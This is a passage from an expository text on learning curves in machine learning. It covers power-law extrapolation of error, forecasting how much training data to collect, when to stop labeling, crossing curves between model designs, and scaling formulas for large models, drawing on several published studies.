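|---|---|
| No improvement beyond the pilot | 0.274 |
| Power law fitted by least squares | 0.260 |
| Power law with a prior from other studies | 0.180 |

Ordinary extrapolation was barely better than assuming that more data would change nothing. The prior, which describes the usual parameters for each type of task, helped much more. Like a shared exponent, it supplies information that the pilot lacks. An error of 0.180 is still large relative to the model's average rank correlation of 0.376 on the main benchmark. For a yes-or-no outcome, it corresponds to an error of 0.09 in AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one.

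Wang and colleagues did quantify the uncertainty, with 80 percent intervals that contained 75 percent of the outcomes. They also first tested whether the pilot could predict the outcome by comparing its score with scores for shuffled labels. The test detected a signal in 16 of 20 real tasks and in 1 of 40 tasks with shuffled labels.

### Estimating how much more data to collect

*How Much More Data Do I Need?* (Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) studied how much data networks need for image classification, object detection and segmentation (labeling every pixel). On ImageNet, the network needed 900,000 images to reach 67 percent accuracy. Curves fitted to up to 600,000 images, which had to extrapolate by a factor of only 1.5, were off by 1 to 6 points when predicting the accuracy at 900,000 images, and by 120,000 to 310,000 images when predicting how many were needed.

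They compared the power law with an offset with a logarithm and two formulas that level off, one of them based on the arctangent. When the curves were fitted to the first tenth of ImageNet, the arctangent had an average error of 3.2 percentage points at larger sizes, compared with 23.9 for the power law. Their power law put no ceiling on accuracy, which may help explain its large error. However, the estimate from the arctangent was about 4.5 million images to reach 67 percent accuracy, five times the true need, while the other three formulas ended up close to the right amount. The formula that predicts accuracy best can therefore give the worst estimate of data needs, because a curve that flattens slightly too early stays close to the true accuracy but reaches the target at a much larger sample size.

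Underestimating data needs is easier to fix than overestimating them, because a team can buy more data but can't return what it has labeled. Mahmood and colleagues therefore simulated collecting data in rounds. In each round, a program fits the curve, collects the amount of data estimated from it and measures the new accuracy. If the accuracy is below the target, the program adds the new point to the fit and repeats.

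In the running example, a team that starts with the curve for b = 0.3 collects 1,370 examples and finds an error of 15.4 percent instead of the predicted 14 percent. Because the new point is well above the curve, refitting moves the estimate toward the 2,500 examples actually required. A team that starts with b = 0.8 would give up before collecting anything.

Even with several rounds, data collection guided by the power law tended to stop before reaching the target. Mahmood and colleagues corrected for this by aiming for a stricter target, an error of e − τ instead of e. They chose the smallest τ that would have reached every target on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and used the same τ for the other data sets. The table shows the ratio of data collected to data needed, for the target where this ratio was lowest. A ratio below 1 means that too little data was collected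 for at least one target.

| Data set | 1 round | 5 rounds | 1 round, corrected | 5 rounds, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.03 |
| ImageNet | 0.43 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.07 |
| BDD100K, street scenes | 0.49 | 0.94 | 2.45 | 1.48 |
| nuScenes, road maps from car cameras | 0.58 | 0.94 | 24.58 | 1.07 |
| VOC, everyday objects | 1.08 | 1.10 | 6.42 | 2.03 |

The correction works well with five rounds but can lead to collecting far too much data with one. The inverse formula suggests that this is because the correction raises the data requirement more when the target is closer to the offset. In the running example, a τ of 1 point has the same effect as raising the offset by 1 point. It multiplies the data requirement by 1.8 for a target of 14 percent, but by 4 for a target of 12 percent. A correction that suits one data set can therefore require far too much data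 on another.

Mahmood and colleagues recommend planning for up to five rounds with the correction. In their simulation, they estimated each new accuracy by linear interpolation between measured points instead of training a new network, so real rounds would be noisier. For a team with only one round left, they suggest fitting eight different formulas and using the lowest and highest estimates as bounds. For object detection in street scenes, these bounds contained the amount of data actually needed in 88 percent of cases when the pilot was a tenth of the data, but they ranged from 0.56 to 31 times that amount.

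Very small pilots may need a formula other than a plain power law. In one example from *A meta learning approach to predicting performance and data requirements*, a two-piece power law overestimated the amount of data needed 1.2-fold, compared with 12-fold for a plain power law.

### Does a correlation across tasks make one forecast accurate?

Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Samples to Label for an Application Given a Foundation Model?*, applied the power law to chest X-rays. They took three foundation models (large networks pretrained for reuse on many tasks) and an ordinary ResNet-50, froze the weights and trained only a final layer to detect one of 21 conditions. The training sets had 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 positive cases, then 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 where available, always with five normal X-rays for each positive one. They repeated every run ten times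 and fitted

AUC(n) = α − β·n^(−γ)

where n counts only the positive cases. With error defined as 1 − AUC, this is the power law with an offset, with c = 1 − α, a = β and b = γ.

They then calculated the slope of each fitted curve at five positive cases and compared it with the AUC measured on all available data. The two were strongly correlated across combinations of model and condition, and they concluded that the early slope reliably predicts the eventual plateau. The average error of the forecasts for the full data fell quickly until the fit included about 50 to 100 cases, and fell little after that.

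The correlation is weaker evidence for a single forecast than it sounds. Suppose that each forecast equals the true final AUC plus an independent error. If the errors have standard deviation s and the true values have standard deviation S across tasks, the correlation is

r = 1/√(1 + s²/S²)

The study lists 82 final AUCs, which range from 0.45 to 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.12. Forecasts that typically miss by 0.05 would still have a correlation of 0.92 with these AUCs. But a team that needs an AUC of 0.90 and relies on such a forecast could easily end up at 0.85.

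Part of the correlation also comes from mixing models with different average final AUCs, such as 0.70 for ResNet-50 and 0.90 for XraySigLIP, the best foundation model. For XraySigLIP alone, the standard deviation of final AUC across conditions is 0.07, and the same typical error of 0.05 would give a correlation of only 0.80. A constant bias doesn't affect the correlation, so forecasts that are all 0.1 too high could correlate perfectly with the outcomes. A high correlation helps a team judge which conditions will be hard to detect, but a team planning one classifier needs to know the typical size of the error.

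The study's own estimates of data needs allow a more direct check. They are forecasts, from fits to fewer than 50 positive cases, of how many cases each model would need to reach an AUC of 0.90. For XraySigLIP, 15 of these forecasts were 161 cases or fewer, and the AUC on all available data was at least 0.90 for 11 of those 15.

| Condition | Forecast cases for 0.90 | AUC on all data |
|---|---|---|
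| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 67 | 0.81 |
| Dilated esophagus | 161 | 0.82 |
| Rib fractures | 92 | 0.87 |
| Calcified aorta | 97 | 0.89 |

Some of these may not be real misses if the full data contained fewer cases than the forecast called for. That is unlikely for atelectasis, which is a very common finding. One possible cause of the misses is that the fit constrained α to between 0.8 and 1, so the curve could not level off below 0.8, yet 36 of the 82 final AUCs were below that.

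A training set with 50 positive cases also requires labeling many more than 50 images. With five normal X-rays for each positive one, the set has 300 images, and for a rare condition radiologists may have to look through thousands to find 50 positives.

### Refitting on the first few points

*Data-Efficient Deep Learning* used six collections of readings from phones and wearable motion sensors. It trained a network to recognize activities or the position of the phone, using ten training sizes from 35,000 to 350,000 samples. It fitted accuracy as a·log n + b, with slope a and intercept b, and refitted the curve as it added sizes. A fit counted as stable when its average deviation from a reference curve, fitted to the full range of sizes, was less than a set percentage. By the fourth size, which leaves an extrapolation factor of 2.5, the fits for four of the six collections were within 5 percent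 of the reference curve on average.

The published equations also give the accuracy that each fit predicts at the largest size.

| Data set | First 2 sizes | First 4 sizes | All 10 sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MotionSense | 93 | 94 | 92 |
| UCI HAR | 93 | 91 | 91 |
| WISDM | 68 | 70 | 68 |
| REALDISP | 93 | 88 | 84 |
| PAMAP2 | 127 | 105 | 87 |

On PAMAP2, even four sample sizes lead to an accuracy forecast above 100 percent. Forecasts for MobilePos, the sixth data set, are also impossible, whether they use two sizes or four. Two sizes were enough for MotionSense and WISDM, but a researcher with only two cannot tell which kind of data set they have.

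As more sample sizes were added to the logarithmic fit, its slope fell from 31.6 to 10.2 on PAMAP2 and from 9.2 to 4.1 on REALDISP. If accuracy grew logarithmically, as the paper concludes, the slope would have stayed the same apart from noise. The drop is what one would expect if the true curves level off. If they do, a team that relies on an early logarithmic fit will collect too little data.

The stability test is also lenient. It compares one fitted curve with another instead of with a held-out measurement, and it averages over all ten sizes, including those already used in the fit. For PAMAP2, the fit to seven sizes passes the 5 percent threshold with an average deviation of 3.8 percent, but at the largest size it predicts an error of about 8 percent, while the full fit predicts 13 percent.

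### When to stop collecting

If a project must reach a fixed target, the team has to weigh the cost of more data against the cost of failure. The later paper by Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning*, turns this into a formula. Let k be the cost of one example, P the penalty for missing the target, n₀ the current training size, and F(n) the probability that n examples are enough. For a single round of collection, the expected cost is

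k·(n − n₀) + P·(1 − F(n))

and another example is worth buying as long as it raises F by more than k/P. In their illustration, a startup pays $1 per image and loses $1 million if its detector misses the target. It should keep collecting while the next 1,000 images have more than a 0.1 percent chance of completing the task. A team that finds it hard to name a penalty can instead choose an acceptable risk. With a risk of 10 percent, it collects the 90th percentile of the estimated data need.

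Their program estimates F by refitting the curve to many random resamples of the measured points and computing the data need from each fit. When there are several rounds of purchases, it plans all the remaining ones together and revises the plan after each round. The table compares the program with plain power-law extrapolation, starting from a tenth of the data. Extra cost is the average overspending relative to the minimum, in only the cases that reached the target.

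| Data set | Rounds | Failures, plain extrapolation | Failures, new method | Extra cost, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 56% | 4% | 99% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 48% | 2% | 19% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 99% | 37% | 49% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 56% | 2% | 10% |
| BDD100K | 1 | 77% | 12% | 203% |
| BDD100K | 5 | 23% | 0% | 35% |

Extra rounds reduce both failures and overspending. The estimate of F accounts for noise but not for the possibility that the formula is wrong, so a team with few measurements should treat the stated risk as a lower bound.

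Raising the accuracy target late in a project can require many more labels. In *How Many Labels Are Enough?*, Machnio, Nielsen and Ghazi (2026) calculated how many labels are needed to classify brain scans when a program selects the most useful images for labeling. Accuracies of 85, 90 and 95 percent took 305, 488 and 936 labels, so the first 5-point increase took 183 more labels and the second took 448 more. These numbers are hardly forecasts, because the pilot used 30 percent of the data, about 1,500 images, and had already passed all three targets.

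Machnio and colleagues also drop any image-selection method whose predicted ceiling is below the target. On a set of skin photographs, one method had a predicted ceiling of 54.7 percent but later reached 68.7 percent. The target was 70 percent, so the decision to drop it happened to be right, but with a target of 65 percent the same rule would have rejected a method that met the target. A predicted ceiling below the target is a poor reason to abandon a project unless the gap is wide.

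Many projects have no fixed target, and every reduction in error is worth something. Suppose each percentage point of error costs V dollars over the life of the system. The next example then saves V·a·b·n^(−b−1), and collection should stop when this falls to the cost k of a label:

n = (a·b·V/k)^(1/(b+1))

With V = $1,000 and k = $1, the running example gives 2,150 examples. The alternative curves with exponents of 0.3 and 0.8 give 3,140 and 1,430. This range is much narrower than for a target of 14 percent because the offset does not appear in the formula. If the running example is the true curve, following either alternative adds only about $250 to the total cost of labels and errors, which is about $16,500.

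The team doesn't need to calculate the final size at the start. The saving from one more example equals V times the data reliance, divided by 2n. At 400 examples, this saving is between $10 and $15 on all three curves, far more than the $1 a label costs, so the team should continue. It can collect another batch, measure the error again and repeat the comparison.

### Data from a different source

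Extrapolating a learning curve requires assuming that new training examples and test examples come from the same source as the pilot data. This assumption can fail when a hospital adds another hospital's scans to its training set, or when it trains a model on its own patients and sells it to other hospitals.

Outside training data can change both the exponent and the offset. In the running example, suppose the learning curve for outside data has the same amplitude and exponent but an offset of 13 percent instead of 10. Reaching 14 percent error then takes 40,000 examples instead of 2,500. If the offset is above 14 percent, no amount of outside data is enough.

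*The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) measured how performance changed when one hospital's training data was replaced with another's. Most replacements made performance significantly worse. Data from the same outside hospital improved the AUC by 0.06 at one hospital and lowered it by 0.04 at another. The changes were similar for a logistic regression and a recurrent neural network, so a team could use the logistic regression to screen possible sources before paying for any of them. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) notes that forecasts of performance extrapolated from pilot data have varied in accuracy, and that adding similar external data has improved them.

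When the model's users differ from the pilot's participants, the pilot's learning curve describes the wrong population. Wang and colleagues used labels from one cohort to predict outcomes in a new one, and their model's average rank correlation was 0.341. Adding labels from 20 patients in the new cohort raised it to 0.389. They consider the shift between cohorts an unsolved problem.

Even one data set can contain several sources, such as different people. *Data-Efficient Deep Learning* divided its recordings into short windows and split the windows, not the people, between training and test data. PAMAP2 contains only nine people, so its learning curve shows how accuracy changes with more recordings of those same nine. In practice, collecting more data would usually mean recruiting new participants, whose movements may be harder to classify.

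The safest approach is to take the test set from the place where the model will be used, add a few different amounts of the new data to the pilot, and fit a curve to the results. *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning* handles two sources with different prices by giving each its own power-law term, but this requires more parameters and the forecasts are less accurate. When Mahmood and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into expensive and cheap categories and allowed one round of data collection, the method missed 33 to 54 percent of the targets, depending on the prices. When it met the target, it overspent by an average of 4 to 42 times the minimum cost. A sum of falling power laws also can't represent outside data that make the model worse.

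## Choosing between designs whose curves may cross

The least compute-intensive way to choose between designs is to train each candidate once on the same small sample and keep the one with the lowest error. This requires no fitted curve, but it depends on the assumption that the best design on the small sample is also the best at the target size. Cortes and colleagues called this assumption questionable in 1993 and illustrated the problem with three classifiers whose curves cross, so that the best one at 10,000 examples is no longer the best above 15,000.

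Suppose two designs have the same exponent b, offsets c₁ and c₂, and amplitudes a₁ and a₂. Their errors are equal at

n = ((a₂ − a₁)/(c₁ − c₂))^(1/b)

If the two exponents are equal, the curves cross only if the design with the lower offset has the larger amplitude. The larger of the two invented networks from earlier, with an offset of 5 and an amplitude of 300, overtakes the running example at (100/5)² = 400 examples, so a comparison at 100 examples picks the network that does worse at 1,600. If the offsets were also equal, the difference between the errors would be (a₂ − a₁)·n^(−b), which never changes sign. If the exponents differ as well as the offsets and amplitudes, the curves can cross twice.

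The crossing point is hard to forecast because it depends on the difference between two offsets. If the larger network's fitted offset were 7 instead of 5, the forecast crossing would move from 400 to 1,111 examples.

### How often curves cross

*Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression* (Perlich, Provost and Simonoff, 2003) compares two standard kinds of classifier on 36 data sets, the largest with 1.2 million training examples. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, so it needs relatively little data but can represent only simple boundaries between categories. Decision trees can represent much more complicated rules but need more data to find them. Each learning curve is an average over ten random splits of the data set.

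| Outcome | Data sets |
|---|---|
| Curves cross, trees ahead at the largest size | 11 |
| Curves cross, logistic regression ahead at the largest size | 4 |
| One method ahead throughout | 14 |
| No clear difference | 6 |
| Winner depends on the performance measure | 1 |

In all 15 cases where the curves crossed, a smaller sample would have led to a different conclusion. On a collection of patents, the trees overtook logistic regression only above 100,000 examples. In an earlier comparison of 33 algorithms, logistic regression made fewer errors than trees, but the training sets averaged only 900 examples.

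The crossing point also depends on the performance measure. On census income data, the trees became more accurate at about 10,000 examples but still had a lower AUC at 40,000.

Perlich and colleagues found a way to guess, without extrapolating, whether trees or logistic regression will be more accurate with more data. When the best model's AUC was at least 0.85, trees were almost always more accurate at the largest training size. When it was 0.8 or lower and the methods differed, logistic regression was usually better. They suggest training a tree on as much data as possible and trying logistic regression if the AUC is low. However, the trees' AUC was still rising on most data sets, so a small sample can make the classes look harder to separate than they are.

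A team can sometimes avoid the choice by combining the two designs. On California housing data, Perlich and colleagues gave decision trees a logistic regression's predicted probability as an extra input. The combination matched the better method on each side of the crossing and beat both near it.

Viering and Loog consider this study perhaps the most convincing evidence for crossing curves. They also cite Ng and Jordan's comparison of logistic regression with naive Bayes, a classifier that treats the inputs as independent. The two methods' curves crossed on 7 of 15 data sets. Both studies pair a method that makes strong assumptions with one that makes weaker assumptions, and crossings are most likely in such pairs. The curves of two versions of the same neural network may cross much less often. In the 2017 study by Hestness and colleagues, for example, changing the architecture mainly changed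 the curve's amplitude, and a difference in amplitude alone cannot make two curves cross.

### Reading the curve from training and test errors

As described earlier, the method of Cortes and colleagues assumes that training error rises and test error falls symmetrically toward the same offset.

The researcher measures both errors at several intermediate training sizes, then plots the logarithms of their sum and their difference against log n. The sum, 2c, gives a horizontal line whose height yields the offset. The difference, 2a·n^(−b), gives a line whose slope is −b and whose intercept yields the amplitude. The researcher can then calculate the test error at the full size. With the running example, the measurements would be:

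| Training size n | Test error | Training error | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 15 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| 6,400 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 20 | 5 |

The sum again gives an offset of 10. Quadrupling the data halves the difference, so the exponent is 0.5. At 1,600 examples, the difference of 10 equals 2a/40, so the amplitude a is 200.

Two training sizes are enough for three parameters because each run provides two measurements. The offset is also much less sensitive to noise than in a fit to test errors alone. If one of the four measurements is off by 0.43 points, the offset changes by about 0.1 points, because it is calculated from the average of the two sums. The same mistake at 200 examples changed the offset by 5 to 14 points in the earlier calculation from three test errors.

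The amplitudes do not have to be equal. If the training error is c − a′·n^(−b), the difference is (a + a′)·n^(−b), which is still a straight line but gives only the sum of the amplitudes. The researcher then looks for the division between a and a′ that makes

a′ × test error + a × training error

the same at every training size. This constant equals c·(a + a′), which gives the offset. The two exponents must still be equal.

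The method worked very well for linear classifiers, where errors measured on at most 2,560 examples predicted the rest of the curve. Cortes and colleagues then applied it to LeNet, an early convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters across an image) for reading handwritten digits. They had designed a new version with more filters, and training it on the full database of 60,000 digits would take three weeks.

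After training on 12,000 digits, the researchers could already see that the new network would beat the old one, but not by how much. From three points at training sizes up to 12,000, they predicted that its error at 60,000, five times the largest of those sizes, would be less than half that of the old network. They decided that this improvement justified the three-week run, and the measured error agreed well with the prediction. The forecast helped them decide whether to do the full run, since the ranking of the two networks was already clear. This is a single success, though, and the prediction came without a margin of error.

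If a network memorizes its training data, its training error is zero, so the sum and the difference both equal the test error and the two plots are identical. With the test errors in the table, half the sum would fall from 7.5 percent at 1,600 examples to 6.25 percent at 6,400, so it would no longer give an offset. The difference would give an exponent of 0.13 instead of 0.5, because a straight line fitted to it would be a pure power law fitted to the test error. *Small Data, Big Decisions* (Bornschein, Visin and Osindero, 2020) reports that a 101-layer ResNet reached zero training error on some subsets of ImageNet within a few thousand training steps.

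### Curves of convolutional networks

Hoiem and colleagues used learning curves to compare design choices in convolutional networks. The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-100. The errors at 25 images per class come from the fitted curves, and data reliance measures how strongly the error depends on the size of the training set. The pretrained networks had first learned to classify ImageNet images.

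| Design | Error at 25 per class | Error at 400 per class | Data reliance at 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 from scratch | 75.0 | 27.9 | 18.2 |
| ResNet-18 pretrained, last layer trained | 45.6 | 32.4 | 5.6 |
| ResNet-18 pretrained, all weights trained | 43.5 | 18.9 | 7.3 |
| ResNet-50 pretrained, all weights trained | 35.8 | 18.3 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-101 pretrained, all weights trained | 33.5 | 15.0 | 5.0 |
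| ResNet-50 of double width, likewise | 34.3 | 14.0 | 6.0 |
| Six ResNet-18 networks averaged, likewise | 36.9 | 16.0 | 7.1 |

In the curves for pretrained networks, depth helped most with the least data. ResNet-101 beat ResNet-18 by 10 points at 25 images per class and by 3.9 points at 400. This contradicts the common belief that deep networks overfit small training sets, so that depth helps only when there is plenty of data.

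ResNet-101's advantage may come partly from tuning. Going from 18 to 50 layers lowered the error at 400 images by only 0.5 points, and those networks all used a learning rate of 0.001. ResNet-101 lowered it by another 3.4 points, but it used a learning rate of 0.0003.

Doubling the width of ResNet-50 lowered the error by 4.3 points when all the weights were trained, again with a change of learning rate, but didn't help when only the last layer was trained. Averaging six ResNet-18 networks, with 70 million weights in total, was less accurate than using a single ResNet-101 with 45 million. But averaging three ResNet-50 networks was more accurate than using one double-width ResNet-50 on small training sets and less accurate at 400 images, so their learning curves cross.

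Fine-tuning, which trains all the weights of a pretrained network, can also be worthwhile with a small training set, although some believe it needs a large one. On CIFAR-100 it was slightly better than training only the last layer at 25 images per class, and 13.6 points better at 400. On Places365, fine-tuning was ahead by less than a point on the fitted curves at 25 images.

Pretraining lowered both error and data reliance. Hoiem and colleagues also tested whether self-supervised pretraining, which needs no labels, suits small data sets better than supervised pretraining. Networks pretrained with ImageNet's labels did better on both CIFAR-100 and Caltech-101. The choice of optimizer mattered little for pretrained networks on CIFAR-10 but mattered for networks trained from scratch, especially on small training sets.

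Their curves do not show whether pretraining eventually harms a network by tying it to the wrong features. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the fitted curves with and without pretraining cross at about 4,200 images per class. In the alternative fits with an exponent of 0.5, they cross at about 1.3 million. Both crossings are beyond 1,600 images per class, which they consider the limit of accurate extrapolation from these data.

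Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as random crops and mirror images. One might expect it to matter less as real images become plentiful. But on Places365, Hoiem and colleagues found that the error with augmentation at training size n was roughly the error without it at 1.8n. If augmentation multiplies the value of every example by m, the curve becomes

e(mn) = c + a·m^(−b)·n^(−b)

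with the same offset and exponent and a smaller amplitude, so the two curves never cross. The factor of 1.8 is only approximate. For the pretrained ResNet-18 with all weights trained, the published parameters imply a factor of about 1.5 at 25 images per class and 2.2 at 400.

These results come from a few image collections, and most of the CIFAR-100 curves use only one trained network at the largest training set size. Hoiem and colleagues think most of the design questions need fuller study.

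### Two models with almost the same error

Data reliance can distinguish designs that have nearly the same error on the full data set. Hoiem and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models. The first has an error of 25.3 percent on the full data set and a data reliance of 4.6 points, and the second has 25.2 percent and 8.4 points. The approximation based on data reliance gives their errors for other amounts of data.

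| | A quarter of the data | Full data set | Four times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 29.9 | 25.3 | 23.0 |
| Second model | 33.6 | 25.2 | 21.0 |

The second model is better for a team that expects to collect more data, and the first is better for a team that wants to reuse the design on a smaller problem of the same kind. The error on the full data set alone gives almost no reason to prefer either.

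The same approximation shows where two curves cross. If the models have errors e₁ and e₂ and data reliances r₁ and r₂, they are equal at d times the full data set, where

1/√d = 1 − (e₁ − e₂)/(r₁ − r₂)

For the two models above, d is 0.95, so their curves cross just below the full size. If the right-hand side is zero or negative, the approximation gives no crossing.

In a presentation of their work, Hoiem and colleagues compare two networks, one with an error of 27.9 percent and a data reliance of 18.2, the other with an error of 32.4 percent and a data reliance of 5.6. These figures match the first two rows of the CIFAR-100 table, where the first network is trained from scratch and the second is pretrained, with only its last layer then trained. The formula puts the crossing at about 217 images per class, and the full fitted curves cross at about 215. At 100 images per class, the pretrained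 network has the lower fitted error, 37.4 percent against 44.9, but a team that chose it on that basis would have an error 4.5 points higher at 400 images per class.

Noise makes such forecasts less certain than the table of hypothetical models suggests. In the earlier calculations, a forecast for 1,600 examples from four single runs had a standard error of 1.3 points, so the difference between two independent forecasts has a standard error of 1.8 points. If the true difference is 2 points, as in the table, the fitted curves will rank the models correctly about 86 percent of the time, which is still far better than relying on a difference of 0.1 points at the full size.

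### Large networks that keep their order

Bornschein and colleagues propose that crossings are rare among large, well-tuned networks. They hypothesize that if one such architecture has a lower expected error than another at one training size, it also does at every other size, as long as both networks are much larger than needed to fit the training data.

They tested this on handwritten characters, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with training sets ranging from a few examples per class to the full collection. They enlarged each network until doubling its weights brought no noticeable improvement, and chose the learning rate separately for each architecture and training size. To give the hypothesis more chances to fail, they included some deliberately mediocre architectures and an unusual network that processes an image in several glimpses. No pair of curves crossed by more than the uncertainty between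 repeated runs.

These conditions remove the usual causes of a crossing. A network that is too small has a high offset, and poor tuning can raise the error at some training sizes but not at others. Bornschein and colleagues exclude logistic regression from the hypothesis because it could not reach the lowest possible error however much it was enlarged. The same reasoning excludes a pretrained network with frozen features, like the one whose curve crossed another in the experiments by Hoiem and colleagues.

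If two networks approach the same error as the training set grows, comparing them on a small training set can even work better than on a large one. Suppose a second network has the same offset and exponent as the running example but an amplitude of 180 instead of 200. The table gives the difference in error and its standard error when each network is scored on a separate set of 10,000 test images.

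| Training size n | Difference | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.64 | 3.1 |
| 400 | 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 1,600 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 6,400 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.5 |

With small training sets, the random choice of examples adds noise, but repeating the runs takes little compute. If the set is so small that both networks are close to guessing, the difference between them disappears. Bornschein and colleagues found the clearest differences at intermediate sizes in many cases. On ImageNet, training on 128,000 images, a tenth of the collection, gave a clear ranking and took 4 to 7 times fewer steps than training on all the images.

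Bornschein and colleagues know of no theoretical argument for the hypothesis, and their networks' curves on CIFAR-10 were so close together that a small crossing could have gone unnoticed. Their study also compared architectures, so it does not show that a pretrained network keeps its advantage over one trained from scratch. Viering and Loog suspect that the hypothesis has exceptions nobody understands yet.

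### Comparing extrapolation with the last observed value

Crossing curves are useful for choosing a design only if a forecast can identify them. Kielhöfer (2024), in *Comparing Learning Curve Extrapolation Methods in different Contexts*, tested this on pairs of classifiers from a database of 20 learning algorithms, mostly simpler than deep networks, and 248 data sets. He used three methods to predict, from the start of each curve, which classifier would be more accurate at 4,096 examples.

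The simplest method assumes that the classifier with the better last observed value stays ahead. The second extends each curve by fitting a four-parameter formula that had done best in an earlier comparison. The third finds the four most similar curves of the same algorithm on other data sets and averages their values at the target size. The percentages below are calculated from his counts of crossings and correct predictions.

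| Largest size observed | Pairs that cross later | Last value correct | Fitted formula correct | Similar curves correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 34% | 66% | – | 74% |
| 91 | 23% | 77% | 73% | 79% |
| 362 | 15% | 85% | 83% | 84% |
| 2,896 | 4% | 96% | 95% | 93% |

The fitted formula picked the better classifier less often than the last observed value did at all three sizes where they can be compared, though it usually predicted the accuracy itself better. The dash marks the case with only one point, which cannot determine a formula. Kielhöfer, Mohr and van Rijn also conclude in their poster, *Learning curve extrapolation techniques across extrapolation settings*, that the formula generally does not outperform the last value, and Yan and colleagues note that other fitted formulas often don't outperform it either.

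This happens because most pairs of curves do not cross. Departing from the observed order helps only if a predicted crossing is more likely than not to occur. After 91 examples, the fitted formula predicted 5,942 crossings, of which only 41 percent occurred. After 362 examples, 43 percent of its predicted crossings occurred. Crossings predicted from similar curves occurred 57 percent of the time after 91 examples, enough to improve the choice, but only 48 percent of the time after 362. As a rough rule, Kielhöfer recommends using similar curves when the largest observed size is less than a fifth to a tenth of the target size.

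A wrong choice often loses little accuracy, because many classifiers that swap ranks have similar accuracy. When the observed curves were very short, choosing based on similar curves picked the worse classifier in more than 20 percent of pairs, but the average loss was still less than 1.5 percentage points of accuracy.

The test includes all pairs of algorithms, however different, so it favors the last value less than it may seem to. But each point on these curves is an average over 125 splits of the data. With one run per size, both the observed order and the fitted curves would be less reliable. The result also does not apply to two designs whose curves a team has reason to expect will cross, such as a frozen pretrained network and one trained from scratch.

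### When the order is safer than the forecasts

Forecasts can be wrong and still rank designs correctly if they are wrong in the same direction. Suppose a second design has 3 points less error than the running example at every training size. The three exponents that fit the measurements at 100 and 400 examples almost equally well give these forecasts for 1,600:

| | b = 0.3 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
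| Running example | 13.4 | 15.0 | 16.7 |
| Second design | 10.4 | 12.0 | 13.7 |

The two ranges overlap, but the second design is 3 points better as long as both curves have the same exponent. If the first had an exponent of 0.3 and the second 0.8, the order would reverse, with the first at 13.4 percent and the second at 13.7. A shared exponent is more plausible for two versions of a network with the same pretraining and tuning than for designs that learn in quite different ways.

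Data reliance provides a rough check. If one design leads by g points at the largest measured size, and its rival's data reliance is larger by r points, then with d times as much data the lead becomes

g − (1 − 1/√d)·r

At four times the data, the lead shrinks by half of r. If the leader has the larger data reliance, r is negative and the lead grows. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-101 leads ResNet-18 by 3.9 points at 400 images per class, and ResNet-18's data reliance is 2.3 points higher. The predicted lead at 1,600 images per class is 2.8 points, so even a substantial error in either data reliance would not change the choice. ResNet-50 leads VGG-16, an older architecture, by only 0.8 points at 400 images, and VGG-16's data reliance is 5.5 points higher. VGG-16 should therefore be about 2 points ahead at 1,600 images, which makes the order at 400 images a poor guide to the order at 1,600.

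The lead must also be larger than the noise. If each design is run once and each measurement has an error of 0.43 points, the difference between two designs has a standard error of 0.6 points, so a lead of 0.8 points could easily be due to chance. Scoring both networks on the same test images and training them on the same subsets usually reduces this uncertainty, because part of the noise cancels.

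Even a reliable ranking of designs by average performance may not be enough for a team that will train its chosen design only once. *Learning Curves with Little Data* reports that the distribution of performance across training sets is often skewed, with extreme values, so the mean alone can be a poor basis for choosing.

When the check predicts a reversal near the target, running both candidates at a larger size is more useful than refitting the same points another way. For the two hypothetical models with errors of 25.3 and 25.2 percent, doubling the data should widen the difference from 0.1 to 1.2 points. If the second model is not ahead by then, the forecast of a 2-point advantage at four times the data is probably wrong.

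## Judging large models from small ones

Teams that build language models usually enlarge the network along with its training data, so they have to judge a large model from small ones that read less text. The learning curve then needs a second input. With n training tokens and p weights, the usual formula is

loss = c + a·n^(−b) + a′·p^(−b′)

This is the Chinchilla law written with the letters of the learning curve, so for a network of fixed size the first and last terms make up the offset. In the running example, 3 of the 10 points of offset came from a network that was too small. If that network has 1 million weights and b′ is 0.5, the formula becomes

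e(n, p) = 7 + 200·n^(−0.5) + 3,000·p^(−0.5)

A network with 4 million weights then levels off at 8.5 percent error instead of 10. No network gets below 7 percent, because that much of the error comes from wrong labels and a poor learning rate.

### Testing the formula on small configurations

Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, proposed this sum after noticing that the error followed a power law with an offset in each direction. With the network fixed, more data helped until the network's size became the limit, and with the data fixed, a larger network helped until the data became the limit. They also wanted to cover networks and training sets so small that the model only guesses. If s is the sum above, their full formula is

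e = e₀·s/√(s² + η²)

where e₀ is the error of random guessing and η is one more parameter to fit. When s is much larger than η, the error is close to e₀. When s is much smaller, the error is close to e₀·s/η, which is the plain sum again apart from a constant factor.

They trained image classifiers on six data sets and language models on three, with 42 to 49 combinations of network size and training size for each. On ImageNet, they fitted the formula to the 20 combinations with at most a sixteenth of the weights and at most an eighth of the images, then forecast the error for the six combinations in which both were larger. The relative differences between forecast and true error had a mean of 4.5 percent and a standard deviation of 4.7 percent. If the true error is 25 percent, the forecast is typically off by about 1.6 points. That is accurate enough for planning, but many designs differ by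 less. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the mean was 0.5 percent and the standard deviation 1.7 percent.

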